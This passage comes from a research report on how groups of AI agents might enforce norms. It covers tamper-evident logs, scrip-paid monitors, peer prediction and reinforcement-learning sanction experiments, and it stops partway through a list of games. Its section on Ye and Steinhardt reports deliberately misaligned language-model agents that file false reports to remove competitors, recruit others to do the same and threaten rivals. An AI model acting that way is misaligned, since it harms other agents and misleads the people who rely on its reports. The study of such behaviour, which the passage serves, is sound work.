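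Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace language, because four models cooperated less with agreed digits than with full messages. The evidence is weak. None of the four differences is much larger than its standard error, and the other four models cooperated at least as much with digits.

Two other changes had smaller average effects. Removing the standard instructions' advice on how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium lowered average cooperation only from 86% to 83%. Removing the agents' notes on their own earlier reasoning reduced cooperation to 0% for Kimi and Qwen, while the other six models cooperated at least 97% of the time.

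### Why contagion is missing from the model

Zhu and colleagues' proof that agents never help under private monitoring assumes that a donor and recipient never meet again, and that all other agents base their behaviour on public information only. The second assumption rules out contagion, in which agents react to what they have experienced in private. The proof is therefore consistent with Kandori's and Ellison's results, in which contagion sustains cooperation although each agent sees only its own interactions. Under contagion, punishment can reach an offender through other partners, even if the offender never meets its victim again.

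Contagion fails in an infinitely large population because, as Pei notes, the chance that a chain of partners ever leads back to the offender is zero. An endless game in which no pair meets twice needs an infinite population, since nine agents run out of new partners after 36 rounds. If the nine agents had realized that the game must therefore have a last round, they should have refused to help even when they could gossip, according to Zhu and colleagues' first proposition.

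Kandori and Ellison assume a finite group whose members keep meeting at random and all respond to incentives. The reasoning models' 0% cooperation without messages is therefore weak evidence about whether a small group of agents that keep meeting could enforce a norm through private experience alone.

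## False reports and evidence that cannot be checked

Competing agents often gain by lying, but most of the gossip models assume that a lie gains the reporter nothing. Suppose agents 2 and 7 sell similar services to outside customers, and agent 2 would win some of agent 7's customers if the other agents cut agent 7 off. Agent 2 then has a reason to accuse agent 7 of overuse whether or not it saw any. Agent 4 can't tell an honest accusation from a false one, so it has to ignore both or act on both.

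None of the sceptical argument's five premises is about lying, but false reports can defeat enforcement even when one agent can impose the sanction alone and every message arrives. Agent 4 needs either evidence it can check itself or a reason to trust the witness.

### Proof that any agent can check

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message, and that anyone can check. Two signed messages can be enough to prove a violation. Suppose each agent has to tell the others how many requests it sent. Agent 7 signs a message telling agent 2 that it sent 90 requests in a certain minute, and another telling agent 4 that it sent 60 in the same minute. Anyone who sees both messages knows that agent 7 lied, because nobody else could have signed them. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) calls such a pair a proof of fraud. An honest participant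 can construct one from the two messages alone.

An agent that holds proof of a violation can impose a sanction alone without risk of punishing an innocent agent. It can also attach the proof to its refusal, so that agent 4 doesn't mistake a justified refusal for a violation. The accuser's motives no longer matter, because the proof is equally valid even if it comes from a competitor of agent 7.

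Proof helps less with joint sanctions. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) defines a proof of guilt as a set of messages that could not exist if the accused had followed the protocol, and points out that such proofs can exist without the honest participants agreeing on who is guilty. For example, agent 2 may hold a proof that agent 5 has never seen. Agent 2 still has to send the proof and estimate the chance that it arrived, but no longer has to allow for agent 5 disbelieving it. In the two-key example, a message that arrives with probability 0.9 would be enough.

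Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that produces proofs for a much wider range of violations:

1. Each agent logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry has a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.
2. The sender of a message includes a signed copy of its latest hash, and the receiver replies with one of its own. Both have then committed themselves to everything in their logs up to that point.
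3. Other agents, called witnesses, collect these signed hashes and ask for the log. If the log doesn't match the hashes, they can prove that its owner tampered with it.
4. The witnesses rerun the agent's program on the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, they can prove that the agent departed from its program.

Step 3 catches agents that tell different partners different things. For example, a server with 10 units of storage might promise 8 to one client and 5 to another at the same time. Each promise looks correct to the client that receives it, and the server could keep a separate log for each client. But no single log can match all the hashes the server has signed.

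Haeberlen and colleagues prove that no correct agent obtains a proof against another correct agent. If a violation affects a correct agent through the messages that agent receives, at least one of the guilty agents eventually faces either a proof or permanent suspicion. This guarantee requires that, for every agent, either the agent itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct. The number of messages needed to catch every such violation grows with the square of the group's size, which limits the system to hundreds of agents. If the group accepts a small chance of missing a violation, the overhead for each agent grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

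A system can sign everything without being slow. *IA-CCF* (2021) describes a ledger that processes 47,000 transactions a second and gives clients signed receipts. Anyone can compare these receipts with the ledger to find out who signed contradictory statements.

Step 4 is harder for language models because it requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A model that chooses its words partly at random would fail the test unless the log also recorded the random choices. Owners may also refuse to give competitors a copy of their agent's program. But some norms don't need this step. For example, the witnesses could enforce a limit of 100 requests a minute by counting log entries, if the data service also kept such a log.

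### Violations that leave no proof

The most common problem is silence, because an agent that has not answered a message may be ignoring the sender or may be on a slow network. PeerReview therefore treats a silent agent only as a suspect, and drops the suspicion when the agent answers. Until then, other agents can refuse to deal with the suspect, which pressures a guilty agent without doing lasting harm to an innocent one.

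A log also can't show whether an agent's statements about the outside world are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Similarly, a signature on agent 2's timing measurements would prove that agent 2 reported a slowdown, but not that there was one. Honest agents also can't prove a violation if only the offender's accomplices observed it, the accomplices keep quiet, and their own messages look correct.

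Some violations leave a trace that doesn't show who was at fault. *Primer on data availability checks* (Feist, 2019) discusses a blockchain participant that publishes a summary of new entries but withholds some of the entries. Another participant raises an alarm, and the publisher then releases the missing data. Anyone who checks afterwards finds all the data in place and can't tell whether the publisher had withheld some of it or the alarm was false. The group therefore can't punish either the publisher or the accuser without risking injustice, so anyone can raise false alarms without being punished.

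In Feist's solution, every participant checks for itself by requesting 100 randomly chosen pieces of the data, so nobody has to rely on an alarm. If fewer than half of the pieces were available, the chance of receiving all 100 would be less than 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−30</sup>. The publisher first encodes the data so that a fixed share of the pieces is enough to reconstruct the rest, which prevents it from hiding one small but important part. The ten agents could likewise avoid relying on agent 2 if the data service let them look up any agent's request count.

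### Paying agents to look for violations

Even where proof is available, someone has to look for it, and each agent would rather leave that work to the others. Fines may not fund the work, because an offender can leave an open system and return under a new name. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes paying monitors in scrip, tokens that are useful only inside the system.

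Their agents publish posts on a shared site, and each post costs its author one token. Agents with fewer than a set number of tokens volunteer as monitors, and a randomly chosen volunteer checks each post before it appears. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the post and pays the monitor 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that violate the norm. For example, if one post in five violates the norm, a monitor gets five tokens for each violation found. That averages one token per check, enough to pay for one post.

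The total number of tokens has to stay constant, because nobody would volunteer if there were too many and most agents couldn't post if there were too few. The author's token therefore goes to a randomly chosen agent, and the monitor's reward comes from another randomly chosen agent.

Alechina and colleagues assume that anyone can confirm a violation almost instantly once a monitor has pointed it out. Monitors therefore earn nothing by making false accusations or staying silent about real violations.

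If agents violate the norm only by accident, this mechanism can enforce it perfectly. In one equilibrium, a monitor checks every post and no bad post appears, but it is also an equilibrium for nobody to volunteer. The proof of perfect enforcement requires a large group of patient agents. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times greater, so the result may not apply to a group of ten.

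Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents choose whether to violate the norm. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one. Monitors would then have nothing to find and would stop checking, and agents could again gain from violating the norm.

Alechina and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a small rate of violations, β\*, and pay monitors 1/β\* tokens for each one they find. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad post that gets through is worth κ = 2. The system decides at random whether to check each post after the author has submitted it. If it checks half of them, a bad post is worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so authors do equally well with good and bad posts. To keep violations near β\*, the system checks each post with probability

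1 − β\*/(βκ),

where β is the share of posts that have turned out to be bad. With β\* at 1%, the system checks 50% of posts when 1% are bad. It checks 75% if the share of bad posts rises to 2%, and none if the share falls to 0.5%. The designer can make β\* as small as she likes, but not zero.

The agents can run all this without an administrator. They can draw lots using a protocol that no agent gains by manipulating, and each can keep track of everyone's tokens. In the simplest version, however, the system stops whenever two agents disagree about a balance, so one malicious agent could halt it by lying. Alechina and colleagues suggest using a standard protocol for reaching agreement among unreliable computers, which works if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if agents can sign their messages.

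The scheme suits posts because monitors can inspect them before the posts do harm. Agent 7's extra requests slow the service as soon as it sends them, so a monitor could report them only afterwards, and the group would still need a sanction.

### Paying agents to agree

Two honest agents may read the same log and disagree about whether it shows a violation, for example if the owners never decided whether automatic retries count towards the limit. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards reporters by comparing their reports with one another, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

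The simplest rule pays two reporters whenever they agree. Suppose agents 2 and 5 review a series of disputed cases. Both see no breach in 40% of them, both see a breach in 30%, and they disagree about the remaining 30%. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) uses these probabilities in an example. If agreement pays 1, honest agents earn an average of 0.7 per case. But if both always answered "breach" without looking, they would earn 1 per case.

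Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) fixed this by paying only for agreement beyond chance. The agents still earn 1 if they agree on a case both reviewed, but they lose 1 if agent 2's report on a second case matches agent 5's report on a third. The second and third cases are unrelated, so honest reports on them match only by chance, with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.

| What agents 2 and 5 report | Match on the same case | Match on unrelated cases | Agent 2's average pay |
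|---|---|---|---|
| Both report what they see | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say "breach" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 always says "breach", agent 5 is honest | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Agent 2 reports the opposite of what it sees, agent 5 is honest | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
| Both say "breach" in even-numbered cases only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Agents now earn more by reporting honestly than by always giving the same answer, but honesty is not the only equilibrium. If agent 5 always says "breach", agent 2 earns 0 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to check the log. Shnayder and colleagues explain that every peer-prediction mechanism has an equilibrium like this, in which the reports carry no information. With two agents, two possible answers and only one case, any mechanism that uses only their reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium in which the agents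 earn more than they do by being honest.

In the last row of the table, the agents ignore the evidence and earn more than twice as much as honest agents, because they coordinate on a different signal, the case number. Shnayder and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues (2016) with this objection and a partial remedy, which is to check a random sample of reports against the truth. This remedy requires someone who can find out the truth in at least some cases.

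Peer prediction's most damaging assumption for norm enforcement is that reporters care only about their pay. Shnayder and colleagues state that the method does not cover someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to send customers there. Agent 2 has a similar motive to lie if it profits from agent 7's removal. Larger payments could outweigh its gain from lying, but the group would have to fund them.

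Peer prediction also requires some common knowledge. Neither agent needs to know what the other saw, but the probabilities of their possible observations are assumed to be common knowledge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) relaxes this assumption for language models. Its method scores an answer by how much it helps a separate model, the "expert", predict another participant's answer. If everyone starts with the same probabilities, honest answers form the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. If they start with different ones, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough.

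In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Peer prediction also remained effective when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, while models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A weak agent might therefore be able to assess a stronger agent's reports, although these experiments tested answers to questions rather than accusations against competitors.

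A higher average payment may not persuade a risk-averse agent to report honestly, a problem that newer mechanisms also address. The mechanism in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pays agents for agreeing with a peer about how to rank items. Under the paper's assumptions, if the peer is honest, an honest report is at least as likely as any other to earn any given amount or more, so even risk-averse agents should prefer it.

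*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) combines peer prediction with scrip. A random committee of monitors votes on each post, and a monitor that disagrees with the majority pays one token. A monitor earns nothing for agreeing that a post is acceptable, but gets a large reward for agreeing that it is unacceptable. If one post in twenty is bad, the reward is about 19 tokens. A monitor that always votes "unacceptable" without looking therefore loses one token on each of the 19 good posts and gains about 19 on the bad one, and the exact formula makes this slightly unprofitable.

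If ten monitors each misjudge 10% of posts, a majority approves only about one in 7,000 bad posts. Collusion is also difficult in a large group. If ten of 500 volunteers collude, the chance that two or more of them sit on the same committee of ten is below 1.5%. Honest mistakes give the monitors enough to find, so deliberate violations no longer need to continue at a small rate.

It is still an equilibrium for every monitor to call everything acceptable. Alechina and colleagues expect agents to monitor properly because they assume most agents want the norm enforced, but the payment rule does not ensure proper monitoring.

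### Misaligned agents and false reports

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what competing language-model agents do when they can report one another. They used three simulated environments, each with up to 15 rounds:

- In the social media environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer. The norms prohibit deceptive and discriminatory advertising, among other things.
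- In the chatbot environment, 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms prohibit harmful or deceptive answers and require accuracy.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each may catch up to 100 a round, and the fishery ends if the stock falls below 100. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

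Half of the agents in each group were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by training Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the environments or to reporting. They trained the corresponding good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they prompted agents to misbehave. The mildest prompt was to win at all costs, and the most explicit was to use reports as a weapon.

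Every agent received the norms and could report any other agent, giving a reason. At first, a single report permanently removed its target. The other agents could see who had been removed, but not who had reported them.

The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many more false reports, though nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones in both environments, so the sanction barely distinguished between them. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors. A few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened competitors in private messages.

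In the fishing environment, the same trained agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that removing any competitor helps an advertiser or a chatbot, while a fishing agent gains most from removing those that overfish. This suggests that false reports will be less common when the violation itself harms the reporter, as agent 7's overuse harms agent 2. But agents that had only been told to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

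Bad agents built on a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in the social media and chatbot environments. In the social media environment, increasing the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led bad agents to file more false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

Ye and Steinhardt relied on another language model to decide which agents had broken the norms, and so which reports were false. A more expensive model gave the same verdict on 81–89% of agents, and its verdicts indicated that the first model tended to miss violations. Some reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may therefore have been true.

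The slanderers in the ALIGN tests did much less damage, but there were only two of them, and a bad report there didn't automatically remove anyone.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the original rule with four alternatives:

1. **Naive:** every report removes its target.
2. **Checked:** a small language model, the verifier, looks at the target's last three rounds of visible actions and removes it only if it finds a clear violation.
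3. **Backfire:** the verifier checks each report, and a reporter whose report fails the check is removed instead.
4. **RepVote:** each agent has a reliability score, and its reports count in proportion to that score. The verifier checks the target only when the scores behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3.
5. **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each additional false report takes more valid reports to offset than the one before.

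Under Checked, a false report costs the reporter nothing, so it can try again in the next round. Backfire deters this, but it punishes an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse. The last two mechanisms instead look at a reporter's whole record. If the verifier has accepted v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its score under RepVote is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

and under EscRepVote it is

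(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3 under both rules, so its first report triggers a check. Suppose agent 2 has filed two valid reports and two false ones. Under RepVote, its score is 4/7, or 0.57, and it takes two reports at that score to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, the two false reports add 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 to the denominator, so its score is 4/14, or 0.29, and it takes three reports at that score.

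EscRepVote's escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from offsetting false reports with accurate ones. Out of 300 reports, an agent can file 100 false ones under RepVote without ending below its starting score. It can file 42 with a fixed penalty three times as large, and 9 under EscRepVote.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by the ratio of violators removed to compliant agents removed. A ratio of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher ratios are better. They tested each environment with the trained bad agents and three kinds of prompted ones, for 12 settings in total.

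| Mechanism | Social media, trained agents | Chatbots, trained agents | Fishing, trained agents | Lowest value in the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and it needed less checking than Checked in 8 of them. Backfire did best when the prompts explicitly told agents to abuse reports, since those agents soon removed themselves, but it was worse than random against the trained chatbots. EscRepVote is therefore the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

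Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate test with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 with the trained social media agents, compared with 2.76 in the main results. The same test also varied k, and 3 was best in six of nine settings, with no clear pattern in the other three.

EscRepVote may also work less well over longer periods. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score of any agent that files false reports at a constant rate, however low, eventually falls to zero. This includes honest agents that make occasional mistakes. An agent whose reports are wrong 5% of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, but only 0.38 after 400. Fifteen rounds are too few to show this effect. A system that ran for months would need to stop counting old mistakes or cap the penalty.

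### How decentralized these mechanisms are

Enforcement in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments is only partly decentralized. The agents look for violations and report them, but a platform runs the verifier, keeps the scores and removes offenders. No agent has to predict whether others will join a sanction, because one report can be enough and the platform can remove an offender without the other agents' cooperation. The experiments therefore test whether a central enforcer can rely on private observations from untrustworthy agents, not whether the agents could enforce a norm by themselves.

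The ten agents could take over some of the platform's work. The verifier has only 0.6 billion parameters, so each agent could run its own copy and calculate everyone's scores. Their scores would match only if they used the same list of reports and their copies of the verifier reached the same verdicts. A shared ledger could provide the list. The agents would also need access to the accused agent's actions. The platform has this access because every post and catch passes through it, but in the shared-service case only the data service sees all of agent 7's requests. Without the data service's records or a tamper-evident log, the verifier would have only agent 2's report to check. After agreeing on a verdict, the agents would still have to carry out the sanction themselves, with at least six of them refusing to deal with agent 7.

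## Reinforcement-learning agents and public sanctions

Most of the agents in the earlier sections follow strategies that a theorist or designer wrote for them. Reinforcement-learning agents start without such strategies, so researchers can test whether they would find them on their own. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts a neural network to favor actions that earn more reward. When several agents learn together, researchers can vary what each one observes and see whether punishment and compliance still develop.

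The usual setting is a partially observed Markov game. At each step the game has a state, such as the positions of all the players and berries on a map. Each agent sees only part of that state, typically the squares around it, and picks an action. All the agents' actions, together with chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. The shared data service would fit this description if the state included all ten request counts and each agent saw only its own traffic and delays.

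*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) adds sanctions to this setting. The designers decide which actions count as sanctions, and an agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever it could use one on another agent. In the paper's games, the sanction is a short-range beam. When another agent is in range, firing at it counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval.

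### Learning a norm from a broadcast

Nobody tells these agents what to punish. Each one runs Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, which has two neural networks: a policy that chooses the agent's actions and a classifier. The classifier is given what some agent saw just before an opportunity to sanction, and it predicts whether that agent fired.

Whenever an agent has an opportunity to punish, the system broadcasts what that agent saw and did to all the agents. Each agent trains its own classifier on this record to predict what the group punishes. The agent then receives a bonus α for firing at a target that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty β for firing at any other target. It receives neither if it doesn't fire. In the main experiments, β was twice α.

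This can turn a chance pattern into a norm. Suppose early in training the agents happen to fire slightly more often at grey players than at red ones. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonus makes agents fire at grey players even more often, and agents learn to avoid being grey.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games:

- **Allelopathic Harvest:** 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green.
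- **Clean Up with Startup Problem:** apples grow well only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution much more than the other.

Agents in both games have an incentive to eat rather than work. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and eventually turns grey if it keeps eating without working. The first hit from a beam freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. The same agent can deliver both hits, so this is not a joint sanction.

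The baseline agents used a standard learning algorithm, A3C, without the norm model. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the norm model raised the share of the leading colour above 50% on average. Over 10 runs of the cleaning game, it made agents concentrate on one kind of pollution. Agents with the norm model earned more than the baseline agents in both games, even after subtracting the punishments they suffered. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom the agents fired at rather than from firing less. In the berry game, they fired relatively more at agents that were free-riding or planting the wrong colour.

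The results varied widely from run to run. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers to red or green. The norm model helps a group settle on and enforce a norm, but the norm may be a poor one.

### Making the sanctions private

In ten further runs of the cleaning game, Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent's classifier only on the sanctions that agent had observed. These agents earned more than the baseline but less than agents that received the broadcast. They could therefore learn to enforce a norm from private experience. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single game and the published curves show only the average across runs, not the spread.

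It is also unclear why the broadcast helped. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents without it had far fewer examples to learn from, which made their classifiers noisier. If so, the broadcast helped by supplying more training data rather than by creating common knowledge. One could test this by giving each agent a different set of examples, each as large as the broadcast set.

Even the agents with private sanctions shared a definition of a sanction, which Vinitsky and colleagues assume is common knowledge. The colours also gave every agent accurate information about past behaviour. An agent that met a grey player could detect that the player had been eating without working, even if it had not observed this behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over its face after a cookie has gone missing. The classifier judges a single image, so it could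 not have learned the norm without some visible trace of past behaviour.

The agents have to share the definition, but their learning does not depend on common knowledge of it. An agent's policy depends on what the agent has seen and done and on its own classifier's prediction, and it includes no estimate of what other agents know. The agents would therefore learn the same behaviour even if none of them had any information about whether the others shared the definition.

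The agents use the broadcast only to train their classifiers, so it does not give them usable common knowledge of violations either. Agent 2 learns from the broadcast what the group punishes, but when it decides whether to fire at agent 7, it relies on its own view of agent 7. The broadcast does not alert agent 2 that agent 7 has just broken the norm out of sight.

In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When Vinitsky and colleagues kept training them in the cleaning game, earnings rose sharply and then fell back. One possible reason is that once enforcement has stopped free-riding, the classifiers get no new examples of it being punished and may stop classifying it as something the group disapproves of. Freezing the classifiers avoids this, but they could not then adapt to a later change in the norm.

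### Harmless rules as practice

Agents have to learn to punish well, and this may take practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, look for berries on a map. A berry is worth 4 points, but one kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of berries to that agent drops to 1 point. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which berry poisoned them.

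The experiment had three conditions. One had no rules, another made eating the poisonous berry taboo, and the third added a taboo on eating a certain harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule". An agent that broke a taboo was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target. The punisher lost 20 points if the target was unmarked and gained 15 if it was marked.

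Agents earned more with the taboo on the poisonous berry than with no rules, and more still when the harmless berry was taboo too. Köster and colleagues argue that this is because punishing is much the same skill whatever the rule, whereas complying means learning to avoid a particular berry. A second taboo gives agents more violations to practise on, so they become competent punishers sooner, and others then learn sooner to avoid the poisonous berry. According to the preprint, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), the agents first learn to stop punishing unmarked players.

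The preprint describes the marks as giving agents "a form of mutual knowledge" of the rule. But the marks remove most of the difficulty that this report is about, since they are never wrong and anyone nearby can read them. The payoffs remove the rest, because they don't depend on whether other agents join in. An agent that fires gains 15 if its target is marked and loses 20 if not, so it should fire when it is at least 20/35, or 57%, sure that the target is marked. The formula is the same as the one for joint sanctions, but the probability concerns only the target.

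### When punishing costs more than it earns

The game's designers built in the 15-point reward for punishing a marked agent. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested what happens when punishing a violator leaves the punisher worse off.

In the simulations, five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, agents can punish their own partner, a member of another pair, or either, depending on the version. Every agent has a public reputation, which rises when it cooperates or punishes a defector and falls when it defects or punishes a cooperator. In some versions agents use these reputations to choose their partners. Reputations are always complete and accurate. When an agent decides whether to punish, it sees only what the two players in the pair last did.

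An agent that punishes another loses 10 points, and the target loses 3. If the target is a defector, the punisher also receives a reward, which was 7 points in one set of 20 runs and 12 in the other. Punishers of defectors therefore lost 3 points overall in the first set and gained 2 in the second. No population learned to punish or cooperate in the first set, while all of them came to cooperate in the second.

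This result supports premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that an agent loses by sanctioning alone, as a description of what can go wrong. Agents that punished defectors improved their reputations and could attract better partners, but this was not enough to keep them punishing when they lost 3 points each time. The experiment tested only two rewards, and a larger benefit from a good reputation might have changed the result, so it does not show that learning agents never accept a short-term loss.

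The successful version also depended on accurate observation. An agent gained 2 points by punishing a defector and lost 10 by punishing a cooperator, so on these payoffs alone, punishing was worthwhile only if the agent was at least 83% sure that its target had defected. If agents misread one action in ten, an apparent defection would be that likely to be real only while at least 36% of all actions were defections. Below that rate, agents would lose points on average by punishing, so they would have reason to stop long before defection disappeared, as with the private detectors in the two-key example.

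Groups that could punish members of other pairs cooperated more than groups that could punish only their own partners, and groups that could do both cooperated most and learned fastest. But groups that punished only their own partners earned the most in total, although about 10% of their members kept defecting. Agents in those groups had learned to punish only defectors, while agents in the other groups still punished some cooperators.

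Giving agents more information sometimes reduced cooperation. When Dasgupta and Musolesi let agents see reputations while deciding whether to punish, the populations ended up defecting. They conclude that cooperation benefits when agents punish a player for its latest action rather than earlier ones. In a further test without punishment or choice of partner, public reputations alone did not prevent universal defection.

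### Identifiable and anonymous players

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the visibility of past behaviour for both people and agents. Groups of five played Clean Up, in which players collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow only if somebody leaves to clean a polluted river.

In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players had the same colour and each player saw only their own contribution. The 120 human participants formed 24 groups, and each group played seven rounds of about two minutes in each condition. Hughes and colleagues also trained 120 agents for each condition. Agents in the anonymous condition received a heavily distorted measure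 of one another's cleaning.

Training penalized the agents for cleaning less than the group's average, with a penalty about one-fifteenth as large for cleaning more, so they were not purely selfish. Hughes and colleagues interpret these penalties as a concern for reputation.

People and agents cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. The F ratio for cleaning, which compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation, was 199 for people and 1,091 for agents. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but F ratios do not measure how much more the players cleaned. Identifiable groups also took turns at the river more often, and groups that did so earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn because a player in the orchard can see when a cleaner returns and knows that the river will soon fill up again.

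The human result is more informative than the agents' because people brought their own motives to the game. The agents' concern for reputation works by comparing contributions, so distorting information about contributions was almost bound to weaken that concern.

Neither result shows that common knowledge is necessary. Identifiable players had a shared display, and the instructions explained what their peers could see of them, so they knew about one another's contributions and knew that the others knew. Anonymous players had much less of both kinds of knowledge. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to show people everyone's contributions without telling them that the others had the same display. The actual experiment also changed colours and contribution levels together, so it cannot show which mattered.

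Players in both conditions could give up 4 points to fine another player 40. Hughes and colleagues did not vary this option because they wanted to study reputation, so the study did not test sanctions either. They also built in the norm, and they list as a limitation that all agents need common knowledge that they are expected to clean.

### Ratings that agents learn to give

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents learn for themselves whom to call good, whereas a shared display fixes in advance what counts as a contribution. The 400 agents sit on a square grid, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game with its four neighbours. Every agent learns one policy for playing and another for rating its neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives. Agents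 see only the actions and reputations around them, and nobody tells them that cooperation is good.

A low reputation directly reduces the reward that an agent learns from. If P is its reputation and β a fixed weight, its payoff from the game is multiplied by

β + (1 − β)P.

Suppose β is one half, all of an agent's neighbours cooperate, and the payoff per neighbour is 1.3 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. A defector with a reputation of 0.1 keeps 55% of its payoff, or about 0.72 per neighbour. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 keeps 87.5%, or about 0.88, so cooperating is now better.

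With these payoffs and a loss of 0.3 for cooperating with a defector, 98% of actions were cooperative by the end of training when agents' rewards depended on reputations, compared with 0% when agents could only see reputations. In an easier version, where the reward for defecting was 1.1 and the loss was 0.1, the figures were 100% and 95%. Seeing reputations was therefore enough to produce cooperation when the temptation to defect was small, but not when it was larger.

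Ren and colleagues also tested how much raters should agree. They penalized agents for rating a neighbour differently than the neighbour's other raters did, and varied the weight of this penalty from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.2 produced the most cooperation. When the payoff for defecting was 1.37, a weight of 1 produced the least, even less than no penalty. This fits the results on private reputations in an earlier section, where ratings had to agree most of the time but not always.

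The judgments are not fully private, because an agent needs to know how others rated the same neighbour to calculate the penalty. The formula for improving its ratings also uses its neighbours' policies. Competing owners might not share the ratings or the policies, and they would have little reason to build an agent whose rewards shrink when its neighbours disapprove of it. In the shared-service case, agent 7's neighbours would have to impose that loss themselves by refusing to swap answers.

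### Judging others by the harm they do

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses no shared standard. Each agent trains a detector to find the actions by another player that would most reduce the agent's own reward. The agent counts an action as a defection if the detector gives it more weight than an average action, and it fines worse defections more heavily. Agents can punish only players within their view. With no broadcast or public reputation, this is the closest of these experiments to private monitoring, although the training formula uses all the agents' observations.

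The agents played four games:

- In the Coin Game, two agents earn 1 point for any coin but cost the other agent 2 points by taking a coin of its colour.
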